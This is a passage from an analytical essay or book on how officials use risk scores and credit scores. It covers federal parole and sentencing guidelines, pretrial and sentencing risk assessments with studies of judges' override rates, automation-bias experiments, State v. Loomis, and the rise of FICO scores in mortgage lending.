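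Bovens and Zouridis have the stronger case on small questions. Agency heads could not read 900 rules, and whoever coded a rule that no superior examined effectively controlled it. Agency heads can still gain power when caseworkers lose discretion, because one instruction can then change every decision in the state, while designers settle whatever the instruction leaves open. The 1982 study compared officials with one another, whereas Bovens and Zouridis compared designers with the caseworkers they replaced, so both can be right about the same agency.

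Neither account deals well with outcomes that nobody wanted. No official or programmer in Colorado appears to have set out to deny Medicaid to women with cancer. Calo and Citron report that Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm in 2016, and that the algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. The algorithm's creators and the software vendors also could not or would not explain it.

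## How a parole risk score went from advice to rule

In the early 1970s the US Board of Parole, which decided whether to release federal prisoners under supervision before their sentences ended, adopted a score far simpler than the benefits software in Colorado or Arkansas. It fitted on one page, and an examiner could add it up by hand. The people who used it knew how it worked and could overrule it. Even so, it became one of two numbers that determined the usual prison term for most federal prisoners considered for parole.

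### Adding up points in Illinois

In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed scoring parole candidates on facts linked to success on parole, then working out how often people with each score broke parole. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist in Chicago, put the idea into practice in 1928. Schuessler (1955) describes his method in *Parole Prediction*, a history of the field. Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 facts, such as type of offence and nationality. For each fact, he compared the violation rate in each group with the rate for all the men. If married men broke parole less often than average, for example, a married man got one point, and his points were added up to give his score.

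Burgess's published table covers 1,000 men. Of the 68 with 16 or more points, 1.5 per cent violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of the 25 men with two to four points.

Every fact counted equally, however well it separated good risks from bad ones. Critics objected almost immediately, but weighting the facts turned out to make little difference. George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, and the two sets of scores ranked people in nearly the same order (a correlation of .92).

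Sociologists working as actuaries in Illinois scored 9,000 cases on 27 items to produce a new table in 1938. It soon went out of date. People paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the table predicted, whatever their score. Lloyd Ohlin later found a way to correct the table each year, using results from people who had just finished their first year on parole. He also showed that 12 items worked as well as Burgess's 21, and the state prison switched to the shorter list.

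In the mid-1950s Illinois was still the only state that collected such figures and used them continuously in selecting people for parole. Schuessler put this down to political, legal, economic and ideological causes, but he also thought the tables had achieved little. A review of 22 tables found that they reduced mistakes by an average of only 16 per cent compared with predicting the same outcome for everyone.

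### Nine items and a grid

Hoffman and Beck (1974), who worked in the federal parole board's research unit, explain in *Parole Decision-Making* how they built the Salient Factor Score. They sampled people who left federal prisons in 1970, recorded more than sixty facts from each person's file, and checked what happened over the next two years. A favourable outcome meant no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking release conditions, and no outstanding warrant for absconding. They used 902 cases to build the score and another 1,581 to test it.

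To choose the items, Hoffman and Beck compared 66 variables with the outcomes and kept those with a statistically significant relationship. They then used their judgment to drop some that were rare or overlapped with others, and some that seemed unfair to use, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction. They chose Burgess's simple addition because more elaborate formulas lost their advantage on new cases. Addition also gave examiners fewer chances to make mistakes.

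Suppose a 30-year-old man is in federal prison for forging cheques worth $10,000. He has one earlier conviction, for which he completed probation. On the 1975 version of the form, he would score as follows.

| Item | Points available | The applicant | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 2 for none, 1 for one or two | One | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations | 2 for none, 1 for one or two | None | 2 |
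| Age when first committed to an institution | 1 if 18 or older | 30 | 1 |
| Present offence | 1 if it did not involve car theft | Forgery | 1 |
| Record on parole | 1 if never revoked and no new commitment while on parole | Never on parole | 1 |
| Drug history | 1 if no heroin or opiate dependence | None | 1 |
| Education | 1 for finishing 12th grade or an equivalent | Left after 10th grade | 0 |
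| Employment | 1 for six months' work or full-time study in the last two years | Four months | 0 |
| Home after release | 1 for a plan to live with spouse or children | With his brother | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | | **7** |

The board grouped the twelve possible totals into four bands and combined them with six grades of offence severity. The grid gave the customary time in prison for each combination, assuming good conduct. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) lists forgery of $1,000 to $19,999 as an offence of moderate severity. The table below shows the customary terms for offences of that grade, alongside the results from the 1,581 test cases.

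| Band | Points | Test cases | Favourable outcomes | Customary term for a moderate offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 9–11 | 227 | 91.2% | 12–16 months |
| Good | 6–8 | 459 | 79.1% | 16–20 months |
| Fair | 4–5 | 471 | 68.4% | 20–24 months |
| Poor | 0–3 | 424 | 55.4% | 24–30 months |

With 7 points, the forger is a "good" risk and can expect to serve 16 to 20 months. If he had finished school and worked for two more months, he would have had 9 points and a customary term of 12 to 16 months.

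Equal weighting could be rough, as the point for finishing school shows. Among the 902 people used to build the score, 72.8 per cent of those who had finished school had favourable outcomes, compared with 64.2 per cent of the rest. The gap was more than twice as large between people who planned to live with a spouse or children and those who did not (82.5 against 62.9 per cent), but both items were worth one point.

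In the test cases, the correlation between score and outcome was .277. The maximum possible was about .75, because the outcome could only be favourable or unfavourable, so the score achieved a little over a third of the maximum. It did slightly better than an earlier California instrument that used a more complex formula.

### How the aid became the default

The board tested its guidelines in the Northeast from October 1972 and extended them to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. Hoffman and Beck called the score "an aid". Three decades later, Maxfield, Harer and colleagues (2005) described it in *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* as the board's "main decision-making instrument". The hearing procedure helps explain how the score could be both.

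At a prisoner's first hearing, the examiners filled in a worksheet with the severity grade, the score and the range from the grid. They then considered whether the case called for a different term. They could stay inside the range without giving a reason or getting further approval, but to go outside it they had to explain why and get the approval of an additional examiner. The board also allowed a "clinical override", in which the examiners replaced the score with their own assessment of the risk and justified the change in writing.

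The board's letters to prisoners reflected this difference. Hoffman gives the example of a man who had served 12 months for a $10,000 forgery and had a score of 6. His letter listed the severity grade, the score and the range of 16 to 20 months, and added that a decision outside the guidelines was "not warranted". He had to wait six more months for a review. The board wanted to hold another man, who had stolen several cars, beyond his range of 26 to 32 months, so it had to give specific grounds in his letter. It wrote that he had belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had recently broken prison rules twice.

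Courts generally accepted letters of this kind, so the score, the grade and the range were enough to justify refusing parole. In one 1975 case, a federal court wrote that the prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation".

In the first half of 1975, the board counted 83.8 per cent of 5,993 initial decisions as within the guidelines. Another 8.7 per cent were below the range and 7.5 per cent above it. The 83.8 per cent figure overstates how often examiners chose to stay within the range, because it includes cases in which the length of the sentence left them no choice. Examiners sometimes departed from the range for reasons other than rejecting the score, including medical problems, time already spent in state custody and unusual features of the offence.

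It is harder to tell how many of these decisions the guidelines changed, because the board meant the ranges to express its customary policy and examiners might have chosen similar terms without them. But once examiners had used the grid at the first hearing to set a review date, a prisoner who behaved well could usually expect to leave on or near that date. Of 3,290 regular review hearings in the same six months, 81 per cent ended in parole, and most of the prisoners who were not paroled had broken prison rules.

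The guidelines moved discretion from the hearing panels to the board members who approved the grid. The same happened at agencies that coded their benefit rules, but the board's rules were much easier to see. The board published the guidelines for public comment and planned to review them every six months, whereas Colorado kept its coded rules out of public rule-making.

The researchers who chose the items also had considerable influence. By April 1977 the score no longer included education or living arrangements, and a six-item revision in 1981 dropped employment too. The same forger would score 9 out of 10 on the 1981 version, which made him a "very good" risk. On the grid in use from 1983, his customary term for the same offence would be 10 to 14 months instead of 16 to 20.

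### Consistency and the individual case

The designers argued mainly that unguided discretion had made parole arbitrary. Hoffman thought fixed rules could be just as unfair, and presented the guidelines as a compromise that allowed exceptions. Prisoners received an item-by-item breakdown of their scores, so they could see which facts had counted against them. Publishing the grid also let outsiders object to the policy as a whole.

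In Federal Probation (1985), Beck and Hoffman tested whether examiners applied the guidelines consistently. The commission's own research staff rescored 100 hearings from 1982 without seeing the original results and agreed with the examiners on the range in 86 cases. The disagreement clearly called for a significantly different decision in only three of the other 14. An outside study had found less agreement, though its coders had little practice with parole files. Neither result shows whether the time people served had become more equal since 1972.

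Even the simple items needed interpretation. One item in the 1981 version counted prior commitments of more than 30 days, which could mean the length of the sentence or the time served. The commission issued a manual to settle such questions. Hoffman and Adelberg, in an overview of the score also published in Federal Probation, warned that accurate scoring was considerably harder than it looked.

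The most serious objection was that the score predicted outcomes for groups, not individuals. Hoffman and Beck accepted this and compared the score to a weather report. A 60 per cent chance of rain means it rained on 60 per cent of similar days. People can use that figure to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but they still do not know whether it will rain.

In the test cases, about 71 per cent of outcomes were favourable, as were most of those in the "poor" band. Someone predicting success or failure for each person would therefore have predicted success for everyone, with or without the score. About 235 of the 424 people in the "poor" band stayed out of serious trouble for two years, and the score could not distinguish them from the 189 who did not.

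The score could still help a board decide how to distribute prison time, because the failure rate was about 45 per cent in the "poor" band and 9 per cent in the "very good" band. But among prisoners with moderate offences, those rated "poor" served about twice as long as those rated "very good", largely because of what similar people had done. Hoffman and Beck argued that the fairest policy was the one that made the fewest errors overall. That would count an unnecessary year in prison and a new crime as equal errors, which many people would dispute.

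Abandoning the score would not stop people from being judged by what others have done, because an examiner who relies on experience does this too. But an examiner can notice a change in attitude that none of the nine items covers. The clinical override existed for such cases, and it could be used only if someone was willing to write a justification.

### From parole to sentencing

In 1976 Congress wrote the guidelines into statute and allowed the board, renamed the US Parole Commission, to depart from them only for "good cause" and with specific written reasons. The recognition lag was between two and three years, counting from nationwide use. This shift was more visible than the one at the Dutch student grants office because the board had published its guidelines in 1973. But the parole authority remained the named decision-maker throughout, so the public record showed only a change of method.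 In the fiscal years 1980 to 1982, between 83 and 86 per cent of initial decisions were within the guideline range or departed from it only because of the length of the sentence.

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished parole for later federal crimes and created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges. The guidelines took effect in November 1987. A Senate committee expected judges to depart from them about as often as the parole authorities had departed from their own guidelines, or somewhat less, according to an article by Wilkins, Newton and Steer (1993), reprinted by the U.S. Sentencing Commission.

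The new guidelines also used a grid, with 43 levels of offence seriousness and six criminal history categories. Maxfield, Harer and colleagues (2004) explain in *Measuring Recidivism* that the commission had no time to develop its own measure of criminal history before its deadline. It adapted several elements of the Salient Factor Score and took one from another scale. Research that had begun with people released in 1970 helped determine sentences for crimes committed after 1987.

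Both measures consider how many earlier convictions a person has, how serious and recent they were, and whether the person was on probation or parole at the time of the new offence. But the parole score was only a prediction, while the criminal history category is also meant to reflect blame. The category adds three points for each earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months, with no upper limit on the total. The commission knew that younger people reoffend more often but left out age for policy reasons. It also added points for some violent offences.

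Maxfield and colleagues compared the parole score with the criminal history category using a sample of 6,062 US citizens whom federal courts had sentenced in the 1992 fiscal year. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a worse score than one who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The parole score reached 0.7313 and the criminal history category 0.6992. Adding an experimental age component to the category removed the difference, while the points for violence made no significant contribution. Leaving out age therefore made the commission's category somewhat less accurate, but this may have been reasonable to avoid punishing people more heavily for being young.

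The sentencing guidelines restricted judges more than the original parole guidelines had restricted examiners. A judge could depart from the range only for a factor that the commission had not adequately considered, and a higher court could review the sentence. Kenneth Feinberg, who had helped write the legislation, called the guidelines "the law of the land" in a 1990 dialogue with Judge Stephen Breyer, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission also reprinted.

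According to Wilkins, Newton and Steer, judges stayed within the range in about 81 per cent of cases. They gave lower sentences in another 12 per cent because the defendant had helped prosecutors, and in about 6 per cent for other reasons. Fewer than 2 per cent of sentences were above the range. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, but judges must still calculate the range before sentencing.

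## How often officials overrule the scores they are given

Federal parole examiners mostly stayed within their grid, but they needed a written reason and a colleague's approval to leave it. Most judges who receive a risk score today have more freedom. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, nearly all the American jurisdictions that use scores before trial offer them as advice and generally cannot make judges follow them. Researchers have therefore been able to observe how people use scores they are free to ignore.

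### A parole board that almost always agreed

Officials also defer to other people. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) describes Pennsylvania's parole board in the late 1970s, when it still decided cases without a score or guidelines. Only the board could legally grant or refuse parole, but in practice one interviewer met the prisoner and wrote a recommendation, and the folder then went to three of the five board members for their signatures.

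In a pilot study of 250 applicants, the board's final decision matched the interviewer's recommendation in 98 per cent of cases. In the main study, the board changed the recommendation in one of the 743 cases that ended in a grant or a denial. The interviewers in the main study were board members, so their colleagues may have trusted someone who shared their views and had met the prisoner.

The interviewers in turn relied on a case analyst, a board employee who worked at the prison. They spent five to ten minutes on a typical file and depended on the analyst's summary. The analyst's recommendation was the best single predictor of the decision. Carroll and colleagues also followed 838 released prisoners for a year and found that the interviewers' predictions, which the board had agreed with nearly unanimously, were almost unrelated to how the parolees behaved.

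An override rate of 2 per cent or less can therefore occur in an office without computers, so a similar rate in an office that uses a score does not show that the score has changed who decides.

### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky began using some form of score in pretrial custody decisions in the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The 2011 law also made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could still require money bail but were supposed to give a reason.

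The legal scholar Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the results using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail quite differently after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial had increased slightly, so the judges may have had reason to go back.

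*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used the same law to separate predictions from recommendations, which usually arrive together. A prediction is the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, while a recommendation is advice to the judge on how to respond to that risk. Suppose a judge sees two defendants with the same moderate score, one in May 2011 and one in July, and only the second score comes with a recommendation against money bail. If recommendations mattered only for the information they carry, the judge would treat the two defendants alike.

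Albright compared the change in decisions for low and moderate scores, which came with a recommendation of leniency, with the change for high scores, which did not. She also compared cases just above and below the cut-off before and after June 2011. The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 per cent. This implies that judges had been lenient in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of these cases and were now lenient in 30 to 45 per cent, so they still went against the recommendation more often than not.

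Her explanation is that a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. In Kentucky, that was the legislature. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that some judges obeyed a new law because it was the law.

Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores. Most of the difference came from which judge heard the case, because judges could overrule the recommendation and those in places with more Black defendants did so more often.

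### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, a score below a cut-off came with a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so it probably caused any jump in sentences at the cut-off. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

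The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Judges gave more time to people with high scores and less to people with low ones, so overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

Many of the departures favoured young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as high risks, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' probability of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. This looks more like disagreement with the score's purpose than carelessness about it, and judges kept most of the effective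 control here. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but led to harsher sentences for the young.

Judges used this freedom unevenly. Racial disparities showed no detectable change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

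Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders, and a high score allowed judges to sentence above the normal range. Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, even though the policy could only authorise increases. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges from political attack if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. This is a guess, though several judges told them in interviews that a mistaken release harms a judge more than a mistaken detention. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) also examines how judges use scores to manage their own legitimacy. A judge who already wants to be lenient and cites a low score as cover has followed the recommendation without giving up any control.

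Stevenson and Doleac doubt that scores can implement a policy unless judges face some consequence for departing from them. The federal guidelines fit this view because departing from them did have consequences, although some decisions would probably have matched the guidelines anyway.

### Two trials that hid the score from some judges

To learn how often judges would have agreed with a score anyway, researchers need cases in which the judge never saw it. Such cases come from two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score calculated from age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags a risk of violence. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail, money that a defendant must deposit to go free before trial.

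The first trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). An analysis of 1,891 cases from the first year found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. About a quarter of defendants got cash bail, whether or not the judge received the printout.

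Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of these data case by case. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent of cases where it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so little of the agreement can be attributed to deference.

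When shown the score, the judge released more of the people it marked for release and set cash bail for more of the others. Both changes were modest and they nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from the second trial, which covered four counties in Utah. Judges there made the initial decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They were much harsher than the score, even though they had less other information to go on. When judges did not see the score, 52.7 per cent of all cases had a recommendation for release but an order for cash bail. When they did see it, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Disagreements in the other direction made up about 5 per cent of cases in both groups. Subtracting all the disagreements from 100 per cent gives the Utah row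 below.

| Share of decisions matching the recommendation | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | about 42% | about 48% | about 6 points |

The score's measured influence was nearly the same in Wisconsin and Utah. The middle column alone makes it look far more powerful in Wisconsin, but most of the difference in agreement existed before any judge saw a recommendation.

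The six points are a net figure, so if showing the score moved some decisions towards it and others away, it changed more decisions than that figure indicates. The trials may also understate the score's influence because a judge who sees it in half of all cases can learn which facts affect it and apply the same reasoning in the other half.

Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether following the score would have improved a Dane County judge's decisions. They counted a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well after release, or released someone who would not have. By this measure, showing the judge the recommendation did not improve accuracy, and following it in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, largely because it called for cash bail too often.

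Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reached a less favourable view of judges in another setting. They estimated that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The two studies' results are compatible because the algorithms, courts and measures differ. Together they suggest that overriding a score is neither good nor bad in itself.

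### Experiments on automation bias

The court studies show little sign of the automation bias that Citron suspected among Colorado's caseworkers. The classic evidence for that bias comes from the laboratory. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half of the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

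When the aid failed to report a real event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent on the same events for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases. In both situations the gauges were better evidence than the aid, and students faced no penalty for using them.

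Unlike students in a simulator, judges have experience to weigh against the machine's advice and a reputation at risk. A follow-up by the same three psychologists, published in 2000, suggests that this matters, since participants made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

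In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether or not the advice came from a human. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the difference to officials being more alert after a recent national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, but they could not test that explanation.

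Automation bias is hard to demonstrate if it means deferring to a program more than to a human expert. Pennsylvania's board followed human recommendations almost without exception, so an official could treat a program like a trusted colleague and still hardly ever overrule it.

### A secret score and a written warning

Judges can weigh a score more sensibly if they know how it works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could use a score when nobody in the courtroom knew how it worked. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a drive-by shooting that he denied taking part in. His file included a rating from COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose fairness to Black defendants was already in dispute. The trial judge gave the rating as one of his reasons for refusing probation,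 and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because the company that sold it kept secret how it weighted the factors. The court ruled against him. It held that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that a judge may consider the score as one factor among several. But the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other grounds for the sentence.

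The court also required every report that contains the score to include a written warning to judges that the formula is secret, that it predicts the behaviour of groups, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders.

The ruling protects the judge's formal authority, but its effect on the judge's actual control is doubtful. A warning of this kind gives the judge a reason for caution but no way to tell whether a particular rating is too high or too low. A federal parole examiner could see that a prisoner had lost a point for unemployment and decide not to count it, which a Wisconsin judge cannot do with COMPAS.

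The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which partly reassured the court. He may well have been right, but he had already seen the score, and people's accounts of what they would have done otherwise are poor evidence.

### Telling deference from agreement

The same difficulty affects any low override rate. The two offices described at the beginning both had an override rate of 2 per cent, although officials in one studied every file and those in the other only one in 25. A test could tell them apart by hiding the system's proposal in a random half of cases and having officials decide those unaided. In the first office, their decisions should still match the hidden proposals about 98 per cent of the time. In the second, where officials disagreed with half of the proposals they examined, the match should fall from 98 per cent to about 50.

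An agency can use this design, the one used in Dane County, even where the law requires a person to make every final decision. The design requires enough cases, and staff who can still decide without the system. It should also run for years, because results from the first months can be misleading in either direction. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia used the scores less over time, while officials who handle fewer cases unaided may gradually lose the ability to disagree with the scores.

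A gap still does not prove blind deference, because a careful official may change her mind when she learns something useful from a score. To tell careful officials from passive ones, researchers need cases in which the recommendation is wrong and the file shows it, as the gauges did in the flight simulator. Planting errors in real criminal cases would be indefensible, but errors also occur by accident. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low shifted judges' sentences, even though the facts of the case had not changed.

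## How credit scores and ratings were written into other institutions' rules

Virginia's judges could ignore a risk score because nobody else needed them to use it. American mortgage lenders have had less freedom to ignore credit scores since the late 1990s. Many of them sell their loans soon after making them, and the largest buyers require a credit score with each loan, so a lender selling to them has to order one even if it thinks the score is worthless.

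A private measure can gain authority in this way without becoming more accurate. Other institutions need only require it, reward people for using it, or excuse those who rely on it from judging for themselves. Each of these makes it harder to disagree with the number.

### Points on a card

The operations researchers William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company in California in 1956. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) recounts that they wrote to fifty large lenders about a statistical way to choose customers and got one reply, from the finance company American Investment. By 1958 they had installed the first commercial credit scorecards there, and by 1960 they had a system for its 800 offices.

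The scorecard was a printed card, much like the parole examiners' later worksheet. Shop and office clerks had to use it without calculators, so scoring required only addition. An invented card shows how it worked.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Home | Owns 40, rents 20 |
| Time in present job | Two years or more 30, less than two years 10 |
| Bank account | Yes 20, no 0 |
| Earlier loan from this company | Repaid 30, none 10 |

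A man who rents, has held his job for five years, has a bank account and has never borrowed from the company scores 80. Suppose eight past customers with 80 points repaid for every one who did not, and each further 20 points doubles those odds. The points work like logarithms, so the clerk can multiply the odds by adding points.

If the company earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, it needs at least ten good loans for each bad one to break even. Applicants who score 80 produce eight good loans for each bad one, and those who score 90 produce about eleven, so the managers set the cut-off at 90 and the clerk turns the man away. If the company reduces its loss on a bad loan to $700, it needs only seven good ones. It can then lower the cut-off to 80 and lend to him, although nothing about him has changed.

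In Fair, Isaac's system, too, managers set the cut-off. Before the card reached the clerk, the company's analysts had to decide, among other things, whether a "bad" customer was someone who had missed one payment or someone who had paid nothing for three months, and lenders differed. Women working at home for a few cents a file coded the handwritten payment records, which often required interpretation.

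Each scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop and applied only to the lender whose files it was built from. Someone who applied to three lenders could therefore have three different scores.

### What lending law allowed

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and later widened, prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. In testimony about the Act, the Federal Reserve (2010) explained that a scoring system may not use race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It may use age to predict repayment only if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound".

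That phrase comes from Regulation B, which implements the Act. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" from their key attributes and details of the transaction. A lender who has properly tested such a system may use age more freely than a loan officer who relies on experience.

The law did not require lenders to use scores. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, points out that the definition exists to govern the use of age and does not cover all scoring. But the law gave statistical lending a limited legal advantage and an official standard of soundness. A lender accused of prejudice could also point to a formula that left out race and sex.

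### A score any lender could buy

Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders and sell them. In the late 1970s Fair, Isaac began building scorecards from bureau records alone, at first to help banks choose which people to send credit card offers by post. Banks had been using lists of requirements and rejecting anyone who failed even one. With a score, a good record in one respect could make up for a weakness in another.

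The company still believed that a good scorecard had to fit one lender's customers, but clients wanted something cheaper. According to Poon, the company relented and produced generic scorecards that ran on the bureaus' own computers. The FICO score followed in 1989. All three national bureaus eventually sold scores under that name, calculated with separate formulas but on a common scale. A lender with no statisticians and no past customers could now buy an assessment of almost anyone who had borrowed before.

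The historian Josh Lauer follows American credit reporting over a longer period in *Creditworthy* (2017). According to CEME's review, *'Creditworthy' by Josh Lauer*, a central theme of the book is that trust and integrity remained at the heart of lending even as new technology transformed the business. Poon stresses how much the score changed creditworthiness itself. Lenders had traditionally treated it as part of a person's character, whereas a FICO score reflects how people with similar records have behaved and can change from month to month.

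### Freddie Mac's letter

Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to keep money flowing into home loans. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make new loans, and either keep the mortgages or bundle them into securities for investors. A lender that wants to sell to them has to follow their standards.

Until the mid-1990s those standards filled thick books of guidelines. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) reports that lenders interpreted them so differently that one might grade a loan A-minus and another grade it B. Mortgage brokers, who earned commission on each loan, could also edit the credit reports in an application. Freddie Mac wanted credit data that brokers could not alter. It could have bought raw records from the bureaus and analysed them itself, but it chose the ready-made score and did not explain why, even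 to Fair, Isaac.

In a letter that Poon dates to 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac asked lenders to add bureau scores to their usual review of an applicant's credit history. Guidance it distributed in 1996, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1997), allowed lenders to presume that an applicant who scored above 660 was willing to repay. Lenders were to review applicants with scores from 620 to 660 more fully. Below 620, they were to perform a "particularly detailed review" and treat the score as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances.

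This still allowed a loan to someone with a score of 610, but made it more work to approve than a loan to someone with 670. The letter had a date, but lenders were the named decision-makers both before and after it.

Freddie Mac's evidence for the dividing lines was its finding that borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those with scores above 660. The company intended 660 as a soft minimum, because other strengths in an application could make up for a lower score. Poon found that underwriters, investors and regulators soon treated 660 as the boundary between "prime" and "subprime" lending.

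Fannie Mae followed in October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had turned down. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* supports this account, reporting that Fannie Mae warned lenders not to use it as a dumping ground for their riskiest loans. Once one large buyer screens loans by score, lenders will send the loans it rejects to buyers that don't, so even a sceptical buyer has a reason to follow. Poon gives Fannie Mae's threshold as 660, but according to American Banker, the figure in Fannie Mae's letter was 620.

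Both companies also built the scores into underwriting software, which assesses mortgage applications using data about the borrower, the property and the loan. Freddie Mac's program, Loan Prospector, became available to all its lenders in February 1995. American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* reported that the company expected the program to handle half of its loan purchases by the end of the article's publication year.

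Fannie Mae later removed FICO scores from the risk calculation in its own program, Desktop Underwriter, which now analyses the credit records directly. Yet Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* still requires lenders to request scores from all three bureaus. According to Poon, this is because investors need the scores to compare one bundle of mortgages with another.

Under the same guide, Fannie Mae also does not require lenders to evaluate a borrower's creditworthiness any further if the credit file is complete and accurate enough to make the score valid. The EU's highest court later considered whether a company that only supplies a score has in effect made the decision, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

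### Lending below the line

Under the old guidelines, a loan either met the prime standard or failed it. Scores also ranked the borrowers who failed it, so lenders could charge them more instead of refusing them. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's began using FICO scores to assess bundles of these loans. Poon argues that this common measure helped turn subprime mortgages into something investors around the world could buy. Her account explains how that market became possible better than it explains why the market collapsed in 2007.

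Part of the trouble may have been that lenders relied on the score without the other checks that had once accompanied it. House Oversight Committee Democrats published testimony quoting an internal Freddie Mac email from April 2004. Its writer suspected that FICO predicted mortgage defaults well partly because lenders had traditionally checked so much else. Without those checks, he wrote, "the relationship between FICO and mortgage performance could change".

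A bureau score leaves out, among other things, the size of the borrower's down payment. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* (Avery, Bostic and colleagues, 1996) reports on loans made between 1975 and 1983. Of the loans that covered 91 to 95 per cent of the home's value, 6.2 per cent had ended in default by 1992, compared with 1.1 per cent of those that covered 71 to 80 per cent. A borrower with a score of 680 and almost no down payment could be a worse risk than one with a score of 640 who had put down a quarter of the price.

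### How long it took to permit another score

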